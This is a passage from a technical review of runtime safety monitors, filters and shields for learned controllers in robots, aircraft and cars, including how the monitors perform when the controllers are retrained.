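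Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem is that the plant always stays inside the envelope, whatever the two controllers do, if the module starts with a permanently safe sequence and accepts only permanently safe ones. The proof is by induction. Before each step the stored sequence is permanently safe, and the module can replace it only with another permanently safe one. Executing the first command of either sequence leaves a remainder that is permanently safe from the next state.

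A module that rejected every new sequence would satisfy this theorem while making the advanced controller useless. The transparency theorem therefore gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps control throughout:

- Each of its commands leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists.
- The baseline finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with the proposed command whenever there is one.
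- The module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

These conditions are hard to meet, especially for an unverified baseline. If one of the conditions fails, the plant remains safe, but the stored sequence may take over needlessly.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed to the opposite side of a circle under two controllers that relied on imperfect optimisation. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots arrived, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

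A harder test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions between two aircraft, which Mehmood and colleagues adapted for larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the aircraft took much larger detours under the networks alone. With 15 aircraft, two collided under the networks alone, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to do so.

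Computing time could be a problem in a real flight. On a laptop, the program simulated each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulates the aircraft one after another, checking a one-minute plan for all 15 takes about 16 seconds, but the system makes a new decision every two seconds. Faster code or parallel computing could bring the check under two seconds. The safety theorem also assumes a correct plant model, and the F-16 tests used the same deterministic model for the checks as for the flights.

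### Several baselines and a region that changes

A region computed in advance is quick to check, but it must be valid in every situation the plant may encounter, which makes it small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the slow calculations in advance and combine the results during operation in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

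Jäger and colleagues' robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path along a pavement. How well a baseline can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They therefore divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a separate safe region for each, which takes about 100 minutes per baseline on a laptop. During operation, the decision module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the states that are safe for all of them. On a steady left-hand bend it can ignore right-hand bends, so more states count as safe.

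They also use two settings of one path-following controller as baselines. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one usually returns the robot to the path sooner. A command passes if at least one baseline could recover the robot afterwards. During a recovery, the module can switch to the faster baseline as soon as that is safe. The main controller regains control once the robot is inside a small ellipse, defined by a Lyapunov function, around the path.

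To test the design, Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. Using both baselines helped only a little, letting the main controller drift 44 cm on average before a takeover, compared with 39 or 41 cm with one baseline.

The proof did not carry over to a more realistic simulation with wheel slip, or to the real robot. In the table, the look-ahead is how far ahead the module predicts the effect of the current command. The shortest look-ahead, 0.05 s, is the one-step test. All results are for circular paths.

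| Look-ahead (s) | Largest deviation in realistic simulation (m) | Largest deviation of real robot (m) | Takeovers on real robot | Violations of the 1 m limit on real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 11.44 | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 2.31 | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.11 | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 70 | 0 |

The one-step test is provably safe for the model, but the real robot strayed more than 11 m from its path when using it. The model leaves out wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead compensates for these omissions, but suitable values were found by experiment, so no proof covers the real robot. No violations were observed with a look-ahead of 0.75 s, but that result is still consistent with violations in about 4 per cent of takeovers. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing effects in the proof, which seems the right remedy.

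The final test used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban track. The trusted controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few to tell us much about rare failures. In the earlier tests on the real robot, the decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of the 50 ms available. Jäger and colleagues want to investigate why the worst case is so much slower than the average.

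### The aviation standard

Aviation now has a standard for this kind of design, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is mainly for unmanned aircraft, though parts of it may also suit crewed ones. The standard uses the term "complex function" for the part that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. This can be a neural network, or a bought-in component whose source code is unavailable. Four other parts need enough evidence behind them to count as assured:

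- The input manager checks incoming data before the other assured parts use it, for instance by comparing independent measurements with a model of how they should be related.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state after a takeover.
- The switch connects either the complex function or a recovery function to the aircraft, as the monitor directs.

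The designer sets limits for the aircraft, and any violation of them counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the complex function did. From those limits, the designer derives a separate threshold that triggers the monitor. For the vehicle at the wall, the limit would be the wall and the threshold the stopping distance. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

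Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues wrote *ASTM F3269* while ASTM's members were still voting on the new edition it describes. According to the paper, all four assured parts need the level of assurance that the complex function's task would normally require, even if that is the highest level. The recovery functions may perform less well than the complex function, but they must work safely wherever it operates.

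Every operating condition therefore needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. Suppose a network can fly a drone at up to 60 m/s, but the recovery function works only up to 50 m/s. The designer must either improve the recovery function or limit the drone to that speed. ASTM calls the set of operating conditions that meet both requirements the system's "coverage". The term does not refer to the share of accidents prevented.

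Nagarajan and colleagues say that the standard's requirements are deliberately high-level and leave the implementation to the designer. A manufacturer could use a Lyapunov function, a stored sequence of commands or something else, and would have to verify the resulting requirements for its own aircraft. The 2021 edition also allows manufacturers to upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval, which makes the standard attractive to engineers who retrain a network between flights.

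## Safety filters and shields, and how all the designs compare

Simplex and the veto treat a proposed command as all or nothing. At 29 m from the wall and 18 m/s, the monitor vetoes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², although a much smaller correction would pass the same test. With these values the one-step test becomes

28.8 + 0.305a + 0.0008a² ≤ 29

so any acceleration up to about 0.65 m/s² passes. A safety filter sends the actuators 0.65 instead of 2 and leaves the controller in charge.

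The benefit of this correction lasts only a tenth of a second, because the corrected command uses up the 2 m that the vehicle had to spare. At the next step, the filter allows only full braking. To intervene gradually, the filter has to start earlier, and designers usually use a control barrier function for this.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the vehicle it can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

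h = d − v²/(2b)

The filter permits a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a constant γ. Since d falls at the rate v and v rises at the rate a, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

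a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

On the boundary this requires full braking (a ≤ −b), which the brakes can deliver, so a permitted command always exists. The constant γ sets how early the filter acts when the controller proposes 2 m/s² at 18 m/s.

| γ (per second) | Distance at which the filter first reduces the proposal (m) | Highest acceleration permitted at 29 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4 | +0.67 |
| 5 | 31.8 | −2.67 |
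| 1 | 51.0 | −5.33 |

With γ = 10, the filter almost reproduces the one-step test, because h may fall by its entire present value in a tenth of a second. With γ = 1, the filter intervenes about 22 m earlier but much more gently. If the controller keeps proposing 2 m/s², the vehicle is braking at 2.9 m/s² one second after the filter first acts and at 4.5 m/s² after two seconds.

The condition applies at every instant, but a computer keeps each command fixed for a whole time step. Holding 0.67 m/s² for 0.1 s takes the vehicle about 4 mm outside the safe set. To prevent this, engineers can use a discrete-time version of the condition or add a margin.

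Most plants have several commands, such as steering and braking. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

u_act = the available command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to: rate of change of h under u + α(h) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. It works for plants whose rates of change depend linearly on the command. Each barrier condition then divides the possible commands along a flat boundary. The solution is the permitted command nearest to the proposal. The vehicle has only one command, so its filter takes the smaller of the proposal and the limit. If the disturbance can take any value within a polygon, checking the condition at the corners is enough.

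Hobbs and colleagues call this family active set invariance filtering. Solving the optimisation is easy compared with finding an h for which, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the condition. The vehicle's distance d would not work as h because its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration does not affect immediately, so the filter would have no command to correct a shrinking d.

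When h has no known formula, the filter can simulate the fallback and use the smallest safety margin along the simulated path instead. It must also calculate how a small change in the current state would alter every later point on that path. For a plant with n state variables, this means tracking n² extra quantities, or 144 for a drone with twelve state variables.

The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* avoids this calculation by mixing the proposal with the fallback's command. The fallback's share, λ, is between 0 and 1 and rises as the aircraft approaches the boundary. For the vehicle at 29 m, a λ of about 0.17 would reduce the proposed 2 m/s² to 0.65 m/s². With several commands, the mixture is generally not the permitted command nearest to the proposal, so the filter sacrifices some performance for faster computation.

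This filter has flown on the VISTA F-16 in fourteen test scenarios over five flights. It enforced a geofence and limits on g-forces and altitude, all of which held even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. These flights are much better evidence than a simulation, but the controller was a human, and a network could produce command sequences that no test pilot would think of.

Engineers disagree about how smoothly barrier filters behave. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them partly because they eliminate the chatter of a switch. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as one of the filters' problems, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Both can be right, because the behaviour depends on γ. At 18 m/s, an error of 0.5 m in the measured distance shifts the acceleration limit by 0.17 m/s² if γ is 1, but by 1.7 m/s² if γ is 10. With noisy sensors,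 a filter with a large γ, which intervenes only at the last moment, may therefore jerk the vehicle almost as much as a switch would.

### Keeping a plan in reserve

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the safe set, because it searches for a complete escape plan at every step. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter looks for N commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that

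minimise ‖u_des − u₀‖

subject to these conditions:

- Each planned state follows from the one before it according to the plant model.
- Every planned state and command respects the plant's limits and lies where the model is known to be accurate.
- The last planned state lies in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

The filter sends only u₀ to the actuators, keeps the rest of the plan as a backup, and plans again at the next step. If it later finds no new plan of full length, it searches for a shorter one that ends when the old plan would have ended. With a perfect model such a plan must exist, since the remainder of the old one qualifies. When the old plan's end time arrives, the plant is in the terminal set and the controller for that set takes over.

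For the vehicle at 29 m, the best plan is the same as before: accelerate at 0.65 m/s² for one step and then brake fully. But the filter has to plan far enough ahead to reach the terminal set. If that set contains only states where the vehicle is stopped, a filter that plans two seconds ahead finds no plan at 18 m/s, because stopping takes at least three seconds.

Searching for an escape is worth the extra computation when there are several possible ones. In the highway simulation, a test that checked only one fixed lane change kept overriding a controller whose own lane was clear. A predictive filter could also have checked whether staying in that lane was safe.

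Models are imperfect, so the true path may drift from the planned one. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the plan with a tube that widens with every step and contains the true path with a chosen probability. The plan must stay far enough from the limits for the whole tube to fit within them. The guarantee covers the entire run rather than a single decision, but the filter restricts the controller more as the plan gets longer or the model gets worse. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum, which is little evidence of how fast the search would run on a large plant.

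### Shields for rules about events

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events, so limits on physical quantities alone can't express them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the tank's inlet valve opens or closes, it must stay in its new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Whether the controller may close the valve at 50 litres therefore depends on when the valve last moved.

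Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A shield is a monitor that a program constructs from the rule:

1. The program translates the rule into a safety automaton, a finite diagram that records just enough history to detect a violation. For the tank it records the valve's position and how recently it moved.
2. An engineer supplies a coarse model of the plant. Here, an open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1.
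3. The program combines the automaton and the model, which gives 602 states for the tank.
4. It marks the states that break the rule. It then works backwards, marking every state from which some behaviour in the model would lead to a marked state whatever the controller did.
5. The shield permits a command only if it leads to an unmarked state under every behaviour in the model.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, and when the tank runs low it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. No one set these limits by hand, but they are easy to check. The model distinguishes only levels below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99, so the shield has to keep the level in the middle range. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second raise the level from 93 litres to 99, and three seconds of outflow at 1 litre per second lower it from 4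 to 1.

A shield can either give the controller a list of safe commands before it chooses or replace an unsafe command afterward. In the second arrangement, the controller can submit several commands in order of preference, and the shield takes the first safe one. This suits valves and switches, for which substituting the "nearest" safe command makes little sense.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks a command only when it has to, given what the model allows. But the guarantee no longer holds if the tank leaks 2 litres per second. Their construction treats any departure from the model as a win for the shield, which then permits every command. This makes sense mathematically, since no strategy can be correct for a plant that departs from its model, but in a real tank the same event should set off an alarm and start a fallback.

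Shields also have the same growth in states as the grids used in reachability analysis. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes one remedy, which is to analyse only the next few steps while the plant is running. The published method has no upper limit on its computing time, so it suits systems that can wait for an answer. Some plants behave too randomly for any shield to guarantee safety. A probabilistic shield for such a plant blocks only the commands whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. For plants that mix continuous motion with discrete events, no algorithm can always find the least restrictive shield, so engineers have to simplify the plant model or accept a stricter shield.

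A monitor can also enforce a rule about events on a plant with continuous states. Abate, Feron and Coogan, in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, add the automaton's state to the plant's state and define a region of the combined states in which a backup controller can obey the rule forever. The main controller may leave this region if it first submits a plan that leads back under every disturbance in the model. Otherwise the last verified plan runs, and then the backup takes over. The main controller must declare its intended actions but need not carry them out, so the plan shows that a way back exists but reveals little about the controller's target.

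### Monitors derived from a proof

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer derive the run-time checks from a model already proven safe. Engineers often write the monitor separately after the proof, which leaves room for mistakes. The proven model allows the controller a choice of commands, and one proof covers all of them. A tool then converts the model into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate at each step.

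The controller monitor checks whether the proven model permits a proposed command in the current state. For the vehicle, this check is the one-step test, and the induction for that test already contains the main proofs that Feng and colleagues ask for. One of them shows that a permitted command always exists, because full braking always passes the test, so full braking is also the fallback after a veto.

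The model monitor takes the previous state, the command and the new state, and checks whether the plant moved as the equations predict. For the vehicle, it uses the same equations of motion as the one-step test.

Suppose the controller requests braking of 6 m/s² from 18 m/s on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s². The model predicts 17.4 m/s after one step, but the vehicle is still moving at 17.6 m/s, and the gap grows by 0.2 m/s with each further step. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.3 m/s, noise alone can make the change between two readings differ from the prediction by up to 0.6 m/s, so the monitor needs four steps to rule out noise. The alarm can't shorten a stop that already uses all the available braking, but it can make the monitor assume weaker brakes from then on, which helps at the next wall. The monitor can't detect the wet road this way if the controller never brakes harder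 than the road allows.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the plant stays safe as long as it behaves as modelled. They trained a simple cruise controller with and without the monitors and tested the results from 12,848 starting positions behind another car. After 100,000 training steps, the unmonitored controller crashed from 10,492 of these positions and the monitored controller from none. When they broke the model's assumptions by occasionally shifting the cars 2 units closer together, the unmonitored controller crashed from 10,561 positions and the monitored controller from 5.

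The monitor could rule out crashes, but it didn't make the controller good at following the car in front. In the undisturbed test, the controller lost track of that car from 12,375 starting positions and followed it properly from only 473.

When the model monitor fails, Fulton and Platzer let the controller try any command, because a proof about the wrong model no longer justifies restricting it. This is defensible for a learner that may return to familiar conditions. It seems reckless for a vehicle near a wall, since braking still helps even if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. A deployed monitor should slow the system down and assume the worst plausible plant.

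### The designs side by side

Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" for both filters and switches, while *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves it for designs that switch to a backup. Measured comparisons are scarce, and Könighofer and colleagues say experiments in this field are hard to compare, partly because it lacks shared benchmarks. The table therefore compares how the designs work rather than their measured performance.

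| | Veto monitor | Simplex | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed besides state and command | Safe set or simulated fallback | Baseline's recoverable region | Barrier function and plant model | Plant model and terminal safe set | Finite plant model and record of events |
| Use of intent | Optional, for early warning | None | None | None | None, but the controller may rank its preferences |
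| Response to danger | Blocks the command, and the fallback acts | Hands control to the baseline | Sends the nearest permitted command | Sends the start of the nearest safe plan, or continues the old one | Removes or replaces the unsafe command |
| Object of proof | The fallback works after every command that passes | The baseline keeps the plant in its region | A permitted command always exists and keeps the plant in the safe set | A valid plan is always in reserve | No behaviour in the model can force a violation |
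| Effect on performance | Abrupt interruptions near the boundary | Longer periods without the learning controller | Small corrections that start early | Small corrections, if the computer keeps up | As little as the model allows, which may be a lot if it is coarse |
| Main weakness | Chatter, and dependence on the fallback | Recoverable region often too small | Barrier function hard to find | Heavy computing at every step | Too many states |

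The designs in these columns overlap. A barrier filter that could choose only between the proposal and the fallback would be a veto monitor. If the fallback then stayed in control until some release condition was met, the design would be Simplex. A predictive filter with a one-step plan and the whole safe set as its terminal set applies the one-step test and sends the passing command nearest the proposal. A predictive filter that could only accept or reject the proposal would work much like Black-Box Simplex, which also keeps its last verified plan.

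The simulated one-step test is called model predictive shielding, although it involves no temporal logic. Kim and colleagues prove that it is a special case of gatekeeper, the variant that also tries switching to the fallback later. Whenever the one-step test accepts the controller's action, gatekeeper does too.

A shield applies the one-step test to a finite plant whose state includes the record of past events. The shield's unmarked states serve as the viability kernel.

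None of the proofs in the table covers false inputs, such as a corrupted camera stream or map that the filter shares with the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* warns about this case. A more elaborate filter may be more vulnerable to false inputs if it needs more data.

### Choosing a design

In many cases, the type of command determines which design fits best. A shield or a veto suits discrete commands, such as those for valves and switches, and the shield is the better of the two when the safety rules involve timing. For continuous commands, such as steering, thrust and braking, a filter can usually preserve more of the controller's original command.

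The plant model matters just as much. A predictive filter makes the best use of a good model if the computer can finish the search in time. With a poor model, its long plans are unreliable, and tests of a fallback on the real plant are better evidence of safety than a plan that works only in the equations. Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex for machines with little computing power and tight deadlines, which seems right, although their own robot needed a longer look-ahead than the proof required.

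Of the four algorithms Hobbs and colleagues compare, only the barrier filter with an explicit safe set works without a fallback. They still recommend one in case the optimisation finds no solution or a disturbance pushes the plant out of the safe set. A plant with no trusted fallback is therefore a poor candidate for any of these designs.

Filters have a further drawback when the controller has gone wrong. A filter applies the safe command nearest to the controller's proposal, which is sensible if the controller has merely misjudged a distance. But if the controller's target is behind the wall, the filter leaves it in charge and lets it keep pushing the vehicle toward the safety boundary, where small errors in the model matter most. Suppose the brakes deliver 5.9 m/s² instead of 6. A veto at 29 m that keeps the brakes on until the vehicle stops leaves it 1.5 m short of the wall. With the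 filter, which permits 0.65 m/s² for one step and then brakes fully, the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.3 m/s. A smaller γ would help, and so would counting the corrections. A controller that needs a correction every few minutes can stay in charge behind a filter, but the fallback should take over if it needs one at every step.

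## Whether the safety argument holds when the controller learns

Manufacturers of automated cars use data from their fleets to retrain the networks that drive, and testing could hardly keep up if every new version needed a fresh safety case. A monitor might remove that need if it is good enough, because its checks don't depend on how the controller works. A theorem that Wan and colleagues published in 2026 supports this view. In a simulation from 2022, however, retraining made a controller safer on its own, but the car crashed more often with the retrained controller and the same monitor as before. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes a much better monitor than the one in the simulation.

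### A bound that holds for any controller

In the theorem, the monitor produces a set of admitted commands at every step. If the command the controller proposes is in the set, it goes to the actuators; otherwise, the fallback takes over. For the vehicle 29 m from the wall at 18 m/s, the set contains every acceleration from −6 to about 0.65 m/s². A command is viable if it keeps the plant within its limits and leaves it in a state from which the fallback still works.

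The theorem has three main conditions:

- The admitted set is sound as a whole. At step t, the probability that it contains even one non-viable command is at most α_t, whichever controller is in use.
- The controller has no way around the monitor.
- Engineers have certified in advance that the plant stays within its limits if it receives only viable commands and the fallback handles the rest. The probability that this certificate fails is at most η, again for any controller.

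Over T steps, it then follows that

probability of a violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

A violation can occur only if the certificate fails or a non-viable command gets through, and a non-viable command can get through only if the admitted set contains one. Adding the probabilities gives the bound.

The bound does not depend on the controller, so it still holds if engineers retrain or replace the controller in the middle of a journey. It holds even for a controller that has access to the true state and the monitor's current errors and tries to cause a crash. A worse controller causes more vetoes but does not change the limit on violations.

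Even a one-in-a-million risk per decision adds up to 3.6 per cent per hour at ten decisions a second. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, which adds no random errors. The remaining statistical risk comes from the state estimate, and a confidence sequence can bound that risk over the whole journey.

The state estimate also has to be reliable for any controller. For example, engineers might calibrate error bounds for a wheel-speed sensor while the current controller drives gently. A retrained controller may brake harder, making the wheels slip and the sensor's errors grow, and the old bounds may then be wrong.

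The guarantee can also be undermined if the monitor uses information from the controller. This does no harm if the information can only shrink the set of actions the monitor allows, but a rule that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence lets the controller bypass the monitor. Synergistic Simplex has a milder form of this problem because its safety layer relies on the learned system's lane estimate, so the safety case has to be re-examined whenever the lane detector is retrained.

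### Repeated proposals

Many monitors test one command at a time instead of computing a set. Suppose that such a test wrongly passes an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time. If the controller makes only one proposal, the risk is 5 per cent. But many planners generate a list of candidates and submit the next one whenever the monitor rejects the last. If all the candidates are unsafe and the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k candidates gets through is

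1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 40 per cent for 10 tries and 92 per cent for 50. Ordinary retrying is enough, even if the controller isn't looking for a weakness in the monitor.

The risk from retrying depends on how the tests' errors are related. If every test relies on the same wrong distance reading, they may all fail together, in which case retrying adds no risk. If no two tests ever fail on the same occasion, 20 tries make a failure certain.

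Computing the whole set avoids the problem. At 29 m, the vehicle's monitor calculates the limit of 0.65 m/s² once, and the controller can then submit fifty different accelerations without increasing the risk. A monitor that has to test commands individually can limit the number of tries and make each test stricter. With ten tries, an error rate of 0.5 per cent per test keeps the chance of at least one error at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

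Wan and colleagues prove that soundness of the whole set is necessary and sufficient for a bound on unsafe proposals that holds for every controller. They note that it is sufficient but not necessary for the safety of the plant, because a command without a certificate may be harmless. The theorem covers only one monitor on one path to the actuators, and it doesn't show that a useful sound monitor exists for a particular plant. Soundness requires extra vetoes where safe and dangerous states look alike to the sensors.

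### A safer controller in a less safe car

Alves and colleagues multiply the rate of danger by the monitor's miss rate. If the miss rate stayed the same after retraining, engineers would need to measure it only once. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents, stays the same when the controller learns.

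The controller was a neural network trained to drive a simulated car and saved at five stages of training. The monitor used lidar and no machine learning. It compared two consecutive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the distance was too short. Each saved version of the controller was tested in 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination.

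The car first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash, to determine whether it would have prevented the crash.

The table compares the controllers from the second and fifth stages, which were the two safest on their own.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
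|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26 per cent less often per kilometre than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both ran with it. Over 1,000 km, the second controller would have caused 690 crashes without the monitor, which would have prevented about 517 of them and failed to prevent 173. The fifth would have caused 510, of which the monitor would have failed to prevent 204. Training had removed many crashes that the monitor could prevent anyway, while crashes that it could not prevent became more common.

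Combining the fifth controller's crash rate with the coverage measured for the second gives an estimate of 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. The simulation gave 0.174, so the estimate is 39 per cent too low.

Terrosi and colleagues don't expect these numbers to apply to real cars. Their car was immature and, even at its best, crashed every few kilometres without the monitor. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. All five saved stages came from one training run, so another run might have gone differently. The monitor still reduced crashes at every stage, although the experiment didn't include any accidents that false alarms might cause.

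They conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change. This could take a very long time. The learner whose record supports a rate of about 10⁻⁵ dangerous conditions per flight hour needs a monitor that misses no more than one danger in 10,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor must catch about 30,000 dangers without a miss. In service, the controller would take about three billion flight hours to produce that many, which is as long as testing the whole system directly. A simulator can produce them much faster, but the result is valid only if the simulated dangers resemble those the new controller would get into.

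### Average dangers and worst cases

Coverage is an average over the dangers that one controller produces, so it can change when the controller is retrained. The theorem's α_t is a worst-case limit that must hold for every controller, so a valid α_t still holds after retraining. The lidar monitor missed between 24 and 46 per cent of crashes, so it was far from sound, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

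Suppose a monitor prevents 90 per cent of collisions with objects straight ahead but only 10 per cent of collisions from the side. Before retraining, the controller gets into ten dangerous situations per million kilometres, nine ahead and one from the side. The monitor misses 0.9 of each kind, so there are 1.8 accidents. After retraining, there are three dangerous situations of each kind, 40 per cent fewer in total, but the unchanged monitor misses 0.3 ahead and 2.7 from the side, so there are 3 accidents. Its coverage has fallen from 82 to 50 per cent.

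Whether engineers can retrain the controller freely therefore depends on the hazard. Retraining doesn't affect a proof that the monitor rules out hitting the wall, or the argument for a possibly perfect monitor. But if the evidence is a measured coverage figure, as it may have to be for side-on collisions at junctions, every retraining raises the question of whether that figure still holds.

Even with a proof, retraining the controller may expose errors in the plant model that the proof relies on. If the brakes are slightly weaker than the model assumes, a cautious controller that always brakes early would never reveal the error, but a faster one that drives up to the boundary and leaves the last stop to the monitor would encounter it on every trip. The certificate's failure probability η has to allow for the faster controller from the start, even if only the cautious one exists so far.

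### Training with the monitor switched on

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries commands and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. If the monitor is active during training, it can prevent crashes, and the controller learns in the same system it will later work in.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training behind a perfect filter does not reduce the controller's long-run performance if the same filter stays on in service. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe command and leaves every safe one unchanged. Any safe way of doing the task therefore works as well behind the filter as without it, so the best result behind the filter is the best safe result.

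A perfect filter requires the viability kernel, which engineers can rarely compute. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated robot car. One simulated the fallback until the car stopped, and it allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary training. With either filter, the final controllers performed at least as well as those trained without one.

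Adding a filter only after training works less well than training with it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. Robots trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of their simulated games. Those given the same filter only after training won between 40 and 54 per cent, because they kept proposing unsafe commands and the filter kept interrupting them. The filter was itself a learned approximation, and even the robots trained with it broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of games.

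### Dependence on the monitor

A controller that always trains with a monitor may not learn to manage without one. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with several kinds of monitor and with none. Only some of the controllers trained with a monitor came to depend on it, and the result could vary between training runs that differed only in their random numbers. In one version of the docking task, controllers succeeded in 92 per cent of tests with the monitor and 34 per cent without it. There was no such difference on the pendulum task.

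Success rates can hide how much a controller depends on its monitor. In tests of a different monitor on the same docking task, the controllers succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the monitor and 83 per cent without it. But the monitor overrode them in an average of 242 out of 349 steps, and without it they broke the speed limits in most steps. Adding safety penalties to the reward reduced the interventions to about one per run, although docking then took twice as long.

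Such heavy use of the monitor adds risk even if nobody switches it off. Suppose the monitor misses one unsafe command in 10,000, at random. A controller that needs one intervention per run would then get an unsafe command through about once in 10,000 runs, while one that needs 242 interventions per run would do so about once in 41 runs.

Later work confirmed that penalties can reduce dependence if they are large enough. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight, subtracting a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of each correction. The scores below measure how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250.

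| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the two lighter penalties, the drones could hardly follow the path without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence with almost no loss in performance. However, every controller in the study broke the limits when it flew without the filter, so penalties do not make it safe to remove a monitor after training.

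A controller's dependence on its monitor matters most when the monitor is unavailable, as Auto GCAS is when the F-16 flies too slowly. A controller trained only with such a system running could perform worst at those times.

### Gaps in the controller's experience

Monitors also limit what a controller can learn about danger. Suppose the vehicle is 29 m from the wall and its safety filter reduces every excessive acceleration to 0.65 m/s². Proposals of 1 and 2 m/s² then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the controller gets no sign that the second was much worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". Adding a penalty on the squared correction restores the difference, because the squared correction is about 0.12 for the smaller proposal and 1.82 for the larger.

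Training on the replacement commands alone seems to make matters worse. Hamilton and colleagues tried this on the docking task, and with one combination of monitor and training algorithm, the controllers never docked and the monitor intervened at almost every step. The Neural Simplex experiments had similar results.

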